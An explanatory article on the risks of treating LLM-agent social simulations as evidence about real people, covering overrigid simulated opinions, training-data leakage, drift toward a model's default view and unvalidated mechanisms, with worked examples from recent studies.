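# Risks of using LLM-driven simulations as evidence for social claims: overrigidity, training-data leakage and unvalidated mechanisms

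## How simulations with language-model agents are used as evidence

In social simulation with language models, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, plays the part of people. Researchers describe a person to the model, ask for that person's answer to a survey question or reaction to a post, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of described people. They then treat the output as evidence about voters, consumers or social media users. Interest has spread beyond universities. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reports on the prospect of election campaigns consulting focus groups of simulated voters. Pollsters have begun to check the method against their own data, and the results so far are discouraging. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic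 surveys estimate the public mood poorly and err most for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Inferences from simulated people to real ones can fail in at least three ways. Simulated people may hold to their attitudes more firmly than real people do. The model's training text may already contain the theory being tested. And the simulation may produce a realistic result through a different process from the one that operates in the real world.

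An LLM agent is a language model prompted to act as one person in a simulation, often with a memory of earlier rounds. The persona is the part of the prompt that describes this person, for example by age, political party and income, or sometimes with a whole life story. The same model usually generates every agent's responses, so a simulation with five hundred agents sends five hundred personas to one model, each in a separate call.

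### From a persona to a finding about society

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small artificial platform to test whether design changes could fix echo chambers, unequal attention and the amplification of extreme voices on social media. They based the agents' personas on the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters' backgrounds, party ties and opinions. Each persona restates one respondent's answers as sentences addressed to the language model.

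*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), which reused the platform, includes an example of the description given to an agent. The agent is a married 32-year-old Californian with a graduate degree and a high income, who voted for Joe Biden and is a strong Democrat. She loves scientists and journalists and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association, yet considers herself only "slightly liberal". She works as a data analyst and likes wine tasting. The loves and hates come from a "feeling thermometer", on which survey respondents rate groups and politicians from 0 to 100. The description tells the agent that it hates those rated 10 or less and loves those rated 90 or more. These lists omit those rated in between.

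Larooij and Törnberg then run 500 such agents for 10,000 steps. At each step, the program picks an agent at random and shows it ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five popular ones from accounts it doesn't. When the choice is whether to write an original post, the program also supplies ten news headlines. The model, prompted with the agent's biography, determines whether the agent posts, reposts or follows someone. The researchers measure the network that these decisions produce.

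For partisan segregation they used the E–I index, which compares ties between the parties (EL, external links) with ties inside them (IL, internal links):

EI = (EL − IL) / (EL + IL)

On the segregation index, −1 means complete segregation. The average over five runs was −0.84, or about eight cross-party ties in every hundred. Attention was also very unequal, with the top tenth of users holding about 75–80% of all followers. Extreme users had only a slight advantage (a correlation of 0.11 between partisanship and followers). Six remedies were then tested, including a chronological feed, hidden follower counts and a feed that favours posts from the other party. The most effective against segregation promoted posts that scored high for empathy and reasoning, but it moved the index only to −0.74, or about thirteen cross-party ties in every hundred.

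Every statement up to this point is about software. In the discussion, Larooij and Törnberg extend their claims to society, suggesting that the problems may be "rooted in the very architecture of social media platforms", because emotional reposting decides who becomes visible and so who gains followers. They describe the base platform as free of recommendation algorithms, which is not quite right, since half of each feed consisted of popular posts from strangers. The chronological feed is the cleaner test, and it did not reduce segregation either. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that LLM agents are black boxes and call the findings a starting point for further inquiry. Press coverage left out most of this caution. The Week's *What an all-bot social network tells us about social media* opened with the questions of why platforms have become so polarised and whether anyone can fix them, and reported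 that the findings gave little hope for the networks its readers use.

### Written rules and written characters

The platform above is a generative agent-based model, and it has two relatives that are easy to confuse with it.

Simulated surveys are the simpler kind of simulation. Each persona answers a question without interacting with other agents, so any error is about individuals or groups. In Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), for example, synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal.

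Older agent-based models use written rules instead of language models. A programmer specifies how each individual behaves, runs many individuals together and looks for a pattern in the group. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, households of two kinds move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and quite mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) notes that researchers use such models especially where experiments on people would be difficult or unethical, and that anyone can inspect the logic that produced the result.

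A generative agent-based model keeps the interaction between agents but replaces the rules with LLM agents. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) defines it as a simulation in which human-like agents generate behaviour, interact in a shared environment and produce a collective outcome. In a rule-based model of opinion, an agent's view might be a number between −1 and 1, and the modeller decides how much that number counts in each decision. In a generative model, the view is a sentence such as "You strongly believe in X". Michailidis and colleagues point out that the language model infers how much this sentence counts against everything else in the prompt. The weight is not written down, so researchers cannot look it up.

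LLM agents can argue, misread a headline or respond to a norm that no programmer formalised, and political talk online plausibly depends on such behaviour. However, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) observes that generative agents risk obscuring the mechanism behind a theory, whereas rule-based models let researchers deduce large-scale patterns from simple rules.

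### *Homo silicus* and the appeal of simulated people

The economist John Horton made an early and influential case for the method in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, a 2023 draft since revised as Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026). Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally, by giving him money, information and preferences and deducing what he would do. Horton proposed that an LLM could serve as *Homo silicus*, an implicit model of a human being. Researchers would give it the same things, then run it to see what it does.

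One of the paper's examples is based on a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. About 82% of respondents thought this unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. Agents on the left objected more than agents on the right, and larger increases generally drew more objections. The simulation produced 2,400 answers to a question that was not in the original survey, and all the paper's experiments took minutes and cost very little. In about half of the combinations, though, all 100 answers were identical, which would be unlikely among 100 real socialists or conservatives.

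The most obvious attractions of simulations are low cost and speed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) collects more ambitious uses from the literature: simulating elites and small minorities whom pollsters struggle to reach, giving questionnaires too long for a human to finish, surveying respondents from the past, and running riskier versions of designs such as the Stanford Prison experiment, which no ethics board would approve with human participants. Larooij and Törnberg turned to simulation because outsiders cannot rebuild a live platform six times and the companies have restricted the data they share.

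Horton and colleagues also defend the method against an old objection to simulation, that researchers can rig the results because they program the agents whose behavior they report. They reply that researchers do not directly control LLM agents. This is true, and it removes one kind of rigging, but it also means that when a surprising pattern appears, the researcher may not know what caused it. Horton and colleagues themselves compare LLM experiments to economic theory, say that the experiments only look like empirical research, and hold that the results still need to be confirmed with people.

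### Exploring, predicting and substituting

How much evidence a simulation owes depends on what somebody does with it.

Exploring means using simulated people to decide what to study in real people. For example, a researcher might try fifty wordings on LLM agents, drop the confusing ones and test the most promising few on human participants. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate". Mistakes in the simulation can waste time and perhaps lead the researcher to miss a discovery, but the conclusions rest on the human results. Even rather poor simulations may help here. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which studies agents that imitate particular individuals, allows for using them to generate hypotheses and screen treatments even when they track those individuals only weakly.

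Predicting means forecasting human data that somebody could collect, such as next month's poll or the result of a planned experiment. Forecasts can be judged by their past accuracy, and LLM agents have had some notable successes. Researchers can also combine predictions with human data. In statistical calibration, they question a human sample and its simulated counterpart, estimate the model's error from the difference, and use that estimate to correct a larger simulated sample. The gains have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 simulated moral decisions to 10,000 human ones and got results at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given.

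Substituting means using simulated data in place of human data to explain how people behave. Researchers typically propose it after a partial success. For example, LLM agents reproduce the main patterns of human play in trust games, and researchers then propose using them to study human trust in general. Hullman and colleagues consider substitution unsuitable for confirmatory research, because agreement in one setting cannot rule out systematic error in another.

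These uses overlap in practice. Larooij and Törnberg present their results as a starting point, which suggests exploration, but the claim that platform architecture causes polarisation is an explanation. The only human data supporting it are the survey answers in the personas. Most of the disagreement about LLM simulation concerns cases like this one.

### The argument from simulation to society

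Somebody who substitutes simulated people for real ones relies, usually without saying so, on an argument with four premises:

1. The agents persist and change as the people do.
2. Training text did not supply the result.
3. The process in the simulation is the process that the claim names.
4. The result survives changes of design on which the theory is silent.

Exploration needs none of these four premises, because a human study follows. Prediction can do without a match between the simulated process and the real one. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) accepts that producing the right pattern is enough for a forecast alone, and objects only when modellers also draw conclusions about situations nobody has observed. Explanation by substitution needs all four premises. Lifelike agents do not make up for a missing premise, though much of the field has worked as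 if they did. The same paper cites a review in which 22 of 35 LLM simulation studies relied mainly on believability for validation, and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns of simulations that become "persuasive narratives rather than scientific instruments".

In the social media experiment, persistence and change matter because the platform, at least as Michailidis and colleagues ran it, repeats the persona in every call to the model. An agent instructed to hate the other party's leader at the start receives the same instruction at the end, whereas a real user might mellow or lose interest in politics. If real users do change in these ways, part of the segregation in the simulation results from the agents' fixed personas.

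Training text matters because echo chambers are among the most discussed ideas about social media, and LLMs have read, by Horton and colleagues' estimate, most if not all of published social science. An agent told that it is a strong Democrat on a social network may follow Democrats because that is how the texts describe such users. (A dispute over the naming game, in which LLM agents converge on shared names for things, turns on the same premise.)

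It is harder to tell from the outcome whether the simulated process matches the real one. Larooij and Törnberg point to a feedback between reactive reposting and network growth. But agents might also follow their own side because their personas specify whom they love and hate, and the finished network would look much the same.

The evidence on how design changes affect the results is mixed. The base result kept its general shape when Larooij and Törnberg replaced GPT-4o-mini with two other models. Michailidis and colleagues held the platform fixed and edited the personas instead. When they removed the party label and the lists of loves and hates, the network moved from near-complete segregation towards the 21.5% of cross-party ties that another study had found among US legislators on Twitter. A defender can answer that the theory accounts for this change, since it requires users who react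 as partisans. That seems fair up to a point, but the edited agents still had an ideology and political concerns, and the full personas had overstated the gap between respondents' feelings towards the two parties by 15 points. However, removing only the loves and hates corrected that gap and left the network segregated.

### How much a simulated result weighs

The four premises all bear on one quantity. Let H be the claim about society and E the result of the simulation. E supports H only so far as P(E given H), the probability of seeing the result if the claim is true, exceeds P(E given not-H), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem gives:

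P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that platform architecture causes segregation, and that the simulation would show segregation with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a simulation that shows segregation should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. But if partisan personas or texts familiar from training would produce a segregated network with probability 0.85 even when architecture is not the cause, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and an equally realistic simulation should raise confidence only to about 51%.

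Hullman and colleagues make a similar comparison for exploratory research, where a rare effect can still support a theory if the effect would be much rarer were the theory false. They also report a test on 156 published experiments in which LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. These are maximum rates and may come from different models. If one model had both rates, it would be about as likely to produce a significant effect whether or not humans show it, so the simulated result would provide almost no evidence either way.

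Researchers can roughly estimate P(E given not-H) by running the simulation with the supposed cause switched off. The chronological feed came close to this for one part of Larooij and Törnberg's account. It broke the loop in which popular posts gain visibility and so become more popular, and the Gini coefficient of followers (0 for perfect equality, 1 for total concentration) fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Within the simulation, that loop drove much of the inequality. Segregation did not fall, so it must have had another source. None of the six interventions separated following from reposting, so it is unknown how often a segregated network would have formed without the feedback that Larooij and Törnberg hold responsible.

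## Overrigidity: simulated people whose attitudes change too little

Overrigidity occurs when simulated people change their attitudes less, over time or in response to others, than the people they represent. It takes three forms, each of which undermines a different kind of conclusion.

An agent may keep giving the same answers for too long. This matters most when a study claims that a belief is permanent. If a simulated town opposes a new power plant as firmly after a year of simulated events as it did at the start, a researcher may conclude that the opposition will last, even though the agents had no way to change their minds. *Too Human to Model* (2025) warns that agents that keep to their roles too well may stagnate regardless of what happens around them.

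An agent's opinions may also match its party's positions too closely. Political scientists use the word constraint for how strongly a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. Constraint describes opinions at a single moment, but too much of it also makes agents rigid, because an agent whose views on taxes, climate and veterans' care all follow from its party can hardly change one of them alone. This can distort claims about polarization. Real Democrats and Republicans often agree about something, and a redesigned feed might bring them together over it. If the agents disagree about everything, the redesign would fail in the simulation, and the researcher might wrongly blame the platform.

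Finally, an agent may not change its view after seeing contrary evidence. This matters for claims about persuasion, because a fact-check that persuades no agents might still persuade voters.

All three are errors only by comparison with people, and political scientists have argued for sixty years about how firmly people hold their opinions.

### How firmly people hold political opinions

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that most Americans' political opinions were only loosely connected. Opinions come in packages, on this account, mainly because politicians and writers put them together. Nothing in logic forces an opponent of nationalised industry to oppose federal aid to education as well. People who follow politics learn "what goes with what", while others form opinions issue by issue or never form them. (A language model's training text contains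 a great deal of political commentary, so the model has presumably learned the packages very well.)

Converse's evidence included repeated interviews with the same Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so. People's party loyalties were far steadier than their views on any policy.

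In these interviews, answers from the first round predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people were gradually changing their minds, the older answers should have predicted less well. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random each time. On this model, if 13 in 20 people stayed on the same side, 30% had a fixed opinion and 70% were guessing, half of whom landed on the same side again by luck. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about government and private enterprise in fields like housing and electric power, on which Converse thought fewer than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion. It fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

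In 1975 Christopher Achen offered a rival explanation, that ambiguous question wording could produce the same unstable answers from people with settled opinions. Somebody who leans slightly to the left on health insurance might choose a 3 on a seven-point scale one year and a 5 the next without changing their mind. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged the answers to several questions on each subject, which cancels some of this noise, and found much steadier opinions.

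The dispute has lasted because the two explanations predict the same results. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) looked for a test on which their predictions would differ. If vague questions cause the instability, it should affect everyone about equally. They took four economic questions from a US panel of 1972–76 and sorted respondents by whether they could place the presidential candidates correctly on each issue. Among those who got all four right, the averaged answers correlated at 0.88 over four years. Among those who got none right, the correlation was only 0.36, even though averaging had already removed some of the noise. They concluded that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves and that only about 20–40% of citizens hold stable views on many issues.

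The question is still disputed. *Static stability and evolving constraint* found surprisingly stable preferences in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, among both more and less sophisticated citizens. It also found that ideological thinking had increased, so Converse's figures are a poor benchmark for agents meant to represent Americans of the 2020s.

The political scientist Benjamin Lauderdale and co-authors split the variation in survey answers into ideology (what a person's other opinions predict), idiosyncrasy (what other opinions do not predict but the person repeats when asked again) and instability (what the person does not repeat). This division is useful for judging simulated people because a simulation can match the total variation in real answers but get the share of each component wrong.

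### A public of ideologues

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) provide the fullest measurement of these shares in simulated people, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They compared simulated Americans with real ones on three surveys. The first asked 622 online workers 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and asked most of them again ten days later. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), a national survey, from which they used 856 respondents and 12 questions on matters such as abortion, guns and free speech. The third asked 1,284 people about federal spending in five areas.

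Bang and colleagues held out half of the sample for testing. For each real respondent in that half, they wrote a persona with the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and had a language model answer the questions as that persona. They ran all three surveys on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, and also ran the ten-day survey on OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol.

In every combination of model and survey, simulated people's answers were too predictable from their party and their other answers. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in real people. When Bang and colleagues compared one human sample with another, this ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.08. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did in real people. The gap between the average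 Democrat and the average Republican was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, and members of the same party differed too little from one another.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models, did worst on all of these measures. This is a reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem on their own. It is not conclusive, because GPT-6.1-Sol gave all 14 answers in a single response, while the other two models answered each question separately. A model's answers may well be more consistent when its earlier answers are in the context.

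Barrie and Cerina (2026) also found excessive consistency when they compared 28 language models with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*. One of their measures of constraint was the share of all variation that falls along a single dimension. When that share is high, one number, such as a left-right position, can predict much of a person's questionnaire. The simulated respondents had substantially higher constraint than the real ones. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for demographic traits, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so much of the simulated respondents' consistency came from the few facts in their descriptions. The simulated respondents also lacked the secondary patterns in the human data, which might distinguish, for example, people who want both higher taxes and stricter abortion laws.

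Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) used a different benchmark, a large survey of US voters called the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, and also found that models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes.

Excess constraint could also explain some of the segregation on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. However, their personas were richer than those of Bang and colleagues, so the amount of excess constraint may differ.

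### Why added randomness does not help

Researchers try to make the agents less rigid by raising the model's temperature (a setting that makes unlikely answers more probable), telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or giving each persona a life story. All of these can weaken the excess correlations, but Bang and colleagues show that they do so mainly by making each agent answer more randomly, which a check on correlations alone would miss.

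To catch this, they measured test-retest reliability, the correlation between answers that the same respondent gives to the same question at two times. For simulated people it has a simple form:

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within personas)

Reliability is the variance between personas divided by the total variance. Variance between personas is how much their average answers differ, and variance within personas is how much a single persona's answers differ when the model answers the same question again. Suppose half the personas say yes with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The variance between personas is 0.16 and the variance within them is 0.09, so the reliability is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. If every persona said yes with probability 0.5, the group would still split evenly, but the reliability would be zero.

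Unreliable answers make opinions look less strongly connected than they are. If two opinions correlate at 0.6 and each question has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation in the data is only 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.3. A researcher who compares this with a human correlation of 0.3 will think the simulation is right, even though the agents are still ideologues and only their answers have become less consistent. In Lauderdale's terms, the fix makes the agents' answers unstable without giving them the idiosyncratic opinions that people have.

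The table gives some of Bang and colleagues' results for the ten-day survey. Correlation error measures how far the simulated correlations are from the human ones, over all 91 pairs of questions. Reliability is shown as a multiple of the human figure. Bang and colleagues calibrated every simulated group so that the overall answers within each party match those of a separate human sample. "Sharpened" means that they concentrated each persona's probability on its most likely answers, to make the persona's answers more consistent.

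| Respondents | Qwen: correlation error | Qwen: reliability | Gemma: correlation error | Gemma: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary personas | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.64 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary personas, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 2.51 | 0.90 |
| Personas with life stories | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.62 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary personas, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 | 2.71 | 1.07 |
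| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.84 | 1.24 |

With life stories and a higher temperature, Qwen's personas are less than half as reliable as people, although these changes seem to help on other measures. Sharpening restores reliability but raises the correlation error well above its original level. Gemma's ordinary personas are about as consistent as people, but their opinions are much too strongly correlated, and raising the temperature hardly changes either result.

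In a simulated panel, low reliability would look like attitude change. Bang and colleagues counted how often two answers from the same respondent fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. People switched sides over ten days in 8.1% of cases. The Qwen personas, in the versions that did best on a combined score for correlations and reliability, switched in 14.9–18.1%. Their two answers were independent draws from the same prompt, with no time or events in between. A campaign that surveyed such a panel before and after showing it an advert could easily mistake these switches for persuasion.

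Measurement error in human survey answers accounts for some, but not most, of the excess correlation in GPT-6.1-Sol's simulated public. Such error weakens the correlations between people's answers, so agents can look too orderly partly because they answer more reliably. GPT-6.1-Sol's ordinary personas were 1.38 times as reliable as people, and correcting both publics for unreliable answers would cut the excess correlation from about 4.6 times the human level to roughly 3.4 times.

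### Agents that disagree with their own party

As a remedy, Bang and colleagues propose Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP), which give agents some lasting disagreements with their own side. Before an agent answers questions, a program draws its level of political engagement (high for 25% of personas, medium for 35%, low for 40%) and the importance it attaches to six values, such as tradition and security. The program also draws a deviation for each issue, which the prompt expresses in phrases like "somewhat more conservative than most people who share your general politics". Highly engaged personas have no deviations and unengaged ones have many. One persona, a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics, is noticeably more liberal than like-minded people on bank regulation and noticeably more conservative on taxes.

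The draws are random and don't use anyone's actual survey answers. Sharpening then turns a 60% preference between two options into one of about 94%, so the agent usually gives the same answer when asked again. After that, calibration adjusts the totals to match a human sample. Sharpening made ordinary personas worse because it pushed every Democrat towards the same set of answers. It does less harm here because the agents already differ from one another.

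Converse considered whether inattentive citizens have idiosyncratic but stable opinions, and rejected the idea because their answers changed so much between interviews. LPP's design assumes something close to what he rejected. Bang and colleagues' ten-day survey offers some support for this assumption, since independents gave slightly more consistent answers than strong partisans (retest correlations of 0.75 and 0.65). However, partisanship is only a rough stand-in for interest in politics, and ten days is much shorter than two years.

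On Qwen, LPP worked roughly as intended. The personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human 8.1%, and their opinions on unrelated subjects were only slightly too correlated. The correlation error was no lower than that of the noisy alternatives, but the agents answered about as consistently as people. When Bang and colleagues compared all the methods at 90% of human reliability, LPP had the lowest error in each of the six combinations of survey and open model, though its lead was small for the spending survey on Gemma. The content of the added text also mattered, since the error on Qwen rose from 1.68 to 2.10 when they replaced the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines.

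The remaining problems are considerable:

- On Gemma, LPP personas switched sides in only 0.4% of cases, about a twentieth of the human rate. Most types of Gemma persona were already steadier than people, and Bang and colleagues carried over the sharpening that they had chosen for Qwen.
- The deviations affect only the issues that the prompt names. In a test that stated deviations on three subjects and left out veterans' care and taxes, opinions on those two were as tightly connected to the rest as they are for ordinary personas.
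- GPT-6.1-Sol applied each deviation to every question on the subject, so that opinions within a subject became about twice as correlated as in people. After calibration by party, simply telling the model that people hold mixed views worked better.
- Even the good results leave a gap. The error of 1.68 on Qwen means that a typical correlation is off by about 0.18, against 0.12 between two human samples.

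Tuning also would not change the fact that an LPP agent receives its disagreements at the start and keeps them. The method makes agents differ from one another but gives them no reason to change. Bang and colleagues say that real opinion change is outside their scope and advise against replacing surveys of real people with simulated publics.

### What a switching rate implies over time

The distance between 8.1% and 0.4% may not sound like much. To see what it could do to a longer simulation, suppose an opinion has two equally popular sides, coded +1 and −1, and that a person switches with probability s in each interval, regardless of what they did before. Multiply the old position by the new one. The product is +1 with probability 1 − s and −1 with probability s, so on average it is 1 − 2s, which is also the correlation between the two positions. Each further interval multiplies the correlation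 by the same factor:

correlation after t intervals = (1 − 2s)^t

For people in the ten-day survey, s is 0.081. After ten intervals, or a hundred days, the correlation between their starting and final positions is 0.838^10, or about 0.17, and only 59% are on the side where they began. For the LPP personas on Gemma, s is 0.004, so the correlation over the same period is 0.992^10, or about 0.92, and 96% are on the side where they began.

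The example treats every switch as a real change of opinion, which the measurement-error view disputes. If people's true opinions stay fixed and only their answers vary randomly, switches do not accumulate, and the human correlation is about 0.84 after both ten and a hundred days, not far below Gemma's. Converse's interviews also count against the assumption that switches accumulate, because the correlations did not fall as the gap between interviews grew. But if the only cause were random variation at the ten-day rate, more than 18 people in 20 should have been on the same side after two years, and Converse found 13. The questions and the decades differ, so this comparison is not conclusive, but it makes it unlikely that people's answers would be as steady over two years as over ten days.

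There is less doubt about the agents. As long as the persona and the rest of the prompt stay the same, every answer is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, so switches cannot accumulate over time. Gemma's correlation would stay at about 0.99, even higher than the formula gives. Qwen's noisier personas would seem to change their minds constantly but would never drift, since two answers a simulated year apart would differ no more than two answers a minute apart. Detecting this takes a third reading, for the same reason that Converse learned more from three rounds of interviews than he could have from two. Memory and new events can alter the prompt, and then the outcome depends on whether the agent responds to them as a person would.

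### Revising after contrary evidence

The evidence on this last form of rigidity is thinner and less consistent. The clearest case of agents sticking with a choice too long comes from a game of chance. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three language models choose between two planets for 250 rounds, winning or losing 100 gold coins each time. At any moment, either one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, or both won half the time. The instructions warned that the odds could change, but the models weren't told when they did. Psychologists call this kind of task reversal learning, and they call it perseveration when a player keeps choosing the option that used to be better.

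In an earlier experiment with a similar game, people switched planets after about half of their losses. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 switched after 21–24% of losses, and DeepSeek-V3.2 after fewer than 4%. When the odds reversed, people kept choosing the previously better planet for about three rounds on average, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 kept choosing it for seven to eleven rounds and DeepSeek for 20 to 27.

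Some of this persistence is reasonable, because the better planet still loses one round in five. A player who leaves it after every second loss is overreacting, and by that standard the models were sometimes more sensible than the people. DeepSeek's averages of 20 and 27 also need care. The odds never stayed the same for more than 16 rounds, so these averages must include later stretches in which the old favourite was sometimes as good as the alternative or better. Still, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were markedly slower than people to respond to a change. This hardly affected the totals. With reversals in random order, Gemini won 136 rounds on average and people won 137. A simulation can therefore match an overall human score while responding quite differently to change.

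It is unclear how far this applies to political attitudes. The models in the game had no persona or opinions to maintain, and losing a coin is a much clearer signal than an argument about taxes.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them Reddit comments, and asked again. Six language models then simulated each person, starting from that person's actual first answer. All six changed their position more often than people did, but by smaller steps, and took neutral positions too often. Whether that counts as too rigid depends on the claim, because simulations with such agents will overestimate how many people a comment moves but underestimate how many change their views by a large amount.

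Bang and colleagues also tested how their personas reacted to news. Some respondents to the spending survey had first read a news item on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. This shifted people's opinions on the matching kind of spending by about 0.1 standard deviations, but it shifted those of ordinary Qwen personas by 0.64 and LPP personas by 0.39–0.48. On the same survey, ordinary Qwen personas had tied opinions on unrelated subjects too closely together. Personas can therefore have this kind of rigidity and still be too easily persuaded, so a researcher who finds one kind of rigidity cannot assume the others. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that language models are also easier to influence than humans when the new information is what other people think.

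## The opposite error: simulated people who change too easily

LLM agents can also change their views when people would not, or for reasons that would not persuade people. This error is easy to miss because researchers who study discussion hope to see change. When two simulated people's views converge during a conversation, processes other than mutual influence can be responsible, even though influence is the natural conclusion.

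Conformity means moving towards other people's views because other people hold them. Humans conform too, so it is an error only when agents conform more than humans would in the same situation. The agents do influence one another in the simulation, but too strongly, so a simulated town may reach a consensus that an actual town never would.

An agent drifts towards the model's default view when it gives up its assigned opinion for the one the language model expresses when it has no assigned opinion. Because all the agents usually run on one model, they drift towards the same opinion, which looks like agreement.

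Change without persuasion is any change in an agent's answers that would have happened even if no other agent had said anything. Drift, random variation or the agent's own earlier statements can cause it. A researcher who measures opinions only before and after a discussion will attribute all of this change to the discussion.

Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues found in *Systematic biases in LLM simulations of debates* (2024) that simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's stance whatever their persona, and that further training of the model could shift the stance they drifted towards. Later experiments have tried to measure how much of the change in participants' views during a discussion comes from the other participants.

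### A partner's pull and the model's own

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, approached this with a statistical model of conversations between two agents. Each agent has an opinion on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). In simplified form, the expected change in agent i's opinion after a round with agent j is

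change in xᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ)

The first term is the partner's influence, which grows with the distance between the two opinions. The second is drift toward b, the model's default view on the topic, with strength β.

Suppose the agents start at −2 and +2. If only the partner matters and α is 0.25, they move to −1 and +1. If only the default matters, with b at +1 and β at 0.5, they move to −0.5 and +1.5. The gap shrinks from 4 to 2 in both cases, so a researcher who measures only the gap cannot tell which one caused the change. Starting both agents at −2 is a better test. Partner influence would leave them there because they already agree, whereas drift toward the default would move both to −0.5.

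The full version lets both effects weaken over the conversation. It also includes a tendency to agree with whatever statement the survey question contains and an effect of the first speaker's opening position. Brockers and colleagues fitted it to five-round conversations between six fairly small models on twelve topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi.

In all six models, the pull of the default view alone explained more of the movement than any other single factor. The partner's influence usually came second, though its estimated effect tended to be larger than the default's in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Agents in those two models also moved least overall, so the partner's share is large partly because the drift is small. Some agents tended to agree with a statement whatever it claimed. On one model, they moved towards agreeing that Bach is a greater composer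 than Stravinsky, and also towards agreeing that he is not.

An experiment by Brockers and colleagues adds to the evidence for drift from the fitted equation. When they trained one of the models further on Telegram messages expressing a particular opinion about climate change, its agents moved towards that opinion instead. But no humans held the same conversations, so the results can't show whether conversation partners would have influenced people more or less than they influenced the agents.

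### Deliberation among simulated Koreans

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested more directly whether agents need a discussion to change their minds. They took eight policy questions from Korean national surveys, reduced each to a choice between two positions, and put them to 640 Korean personas on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. The personas matched the public poorly from the start. On average, the share choosing a given position differed from the survey figure by 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

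For each debate, Jang and colleagues placed six agents in a "room", three on each side according to the agents' own survey answers. In each of three rounds, every agent read the full transcript and spoke once. Before the debate and after each round, the agents also reported in a private survey which position they were closer to. These answers never appeared in the transcript.

The debates looked lively, with 41–50% of agents changing sides across the six models. On GPT-6-sol, rooms that began evenly split over whether environmental protection should come before economic growth ended with an average of 5.7 out of six agents in favour of protection. Agents also responded to one another. As judged by two other language models, the share of turns that engaged with a specific earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third.

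Jang and colleagues then ran the same agents in monologue. Each agent again spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. Between 39% and 44% of the agents changed sides. The rooms on environmental protection again ended with an average of 5.7 agents in favour. Averaged over the questions, the final count differed between debate and monologue by less than half an agent in five of the six models, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. For the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the difference could be as large as 0.68 agents.

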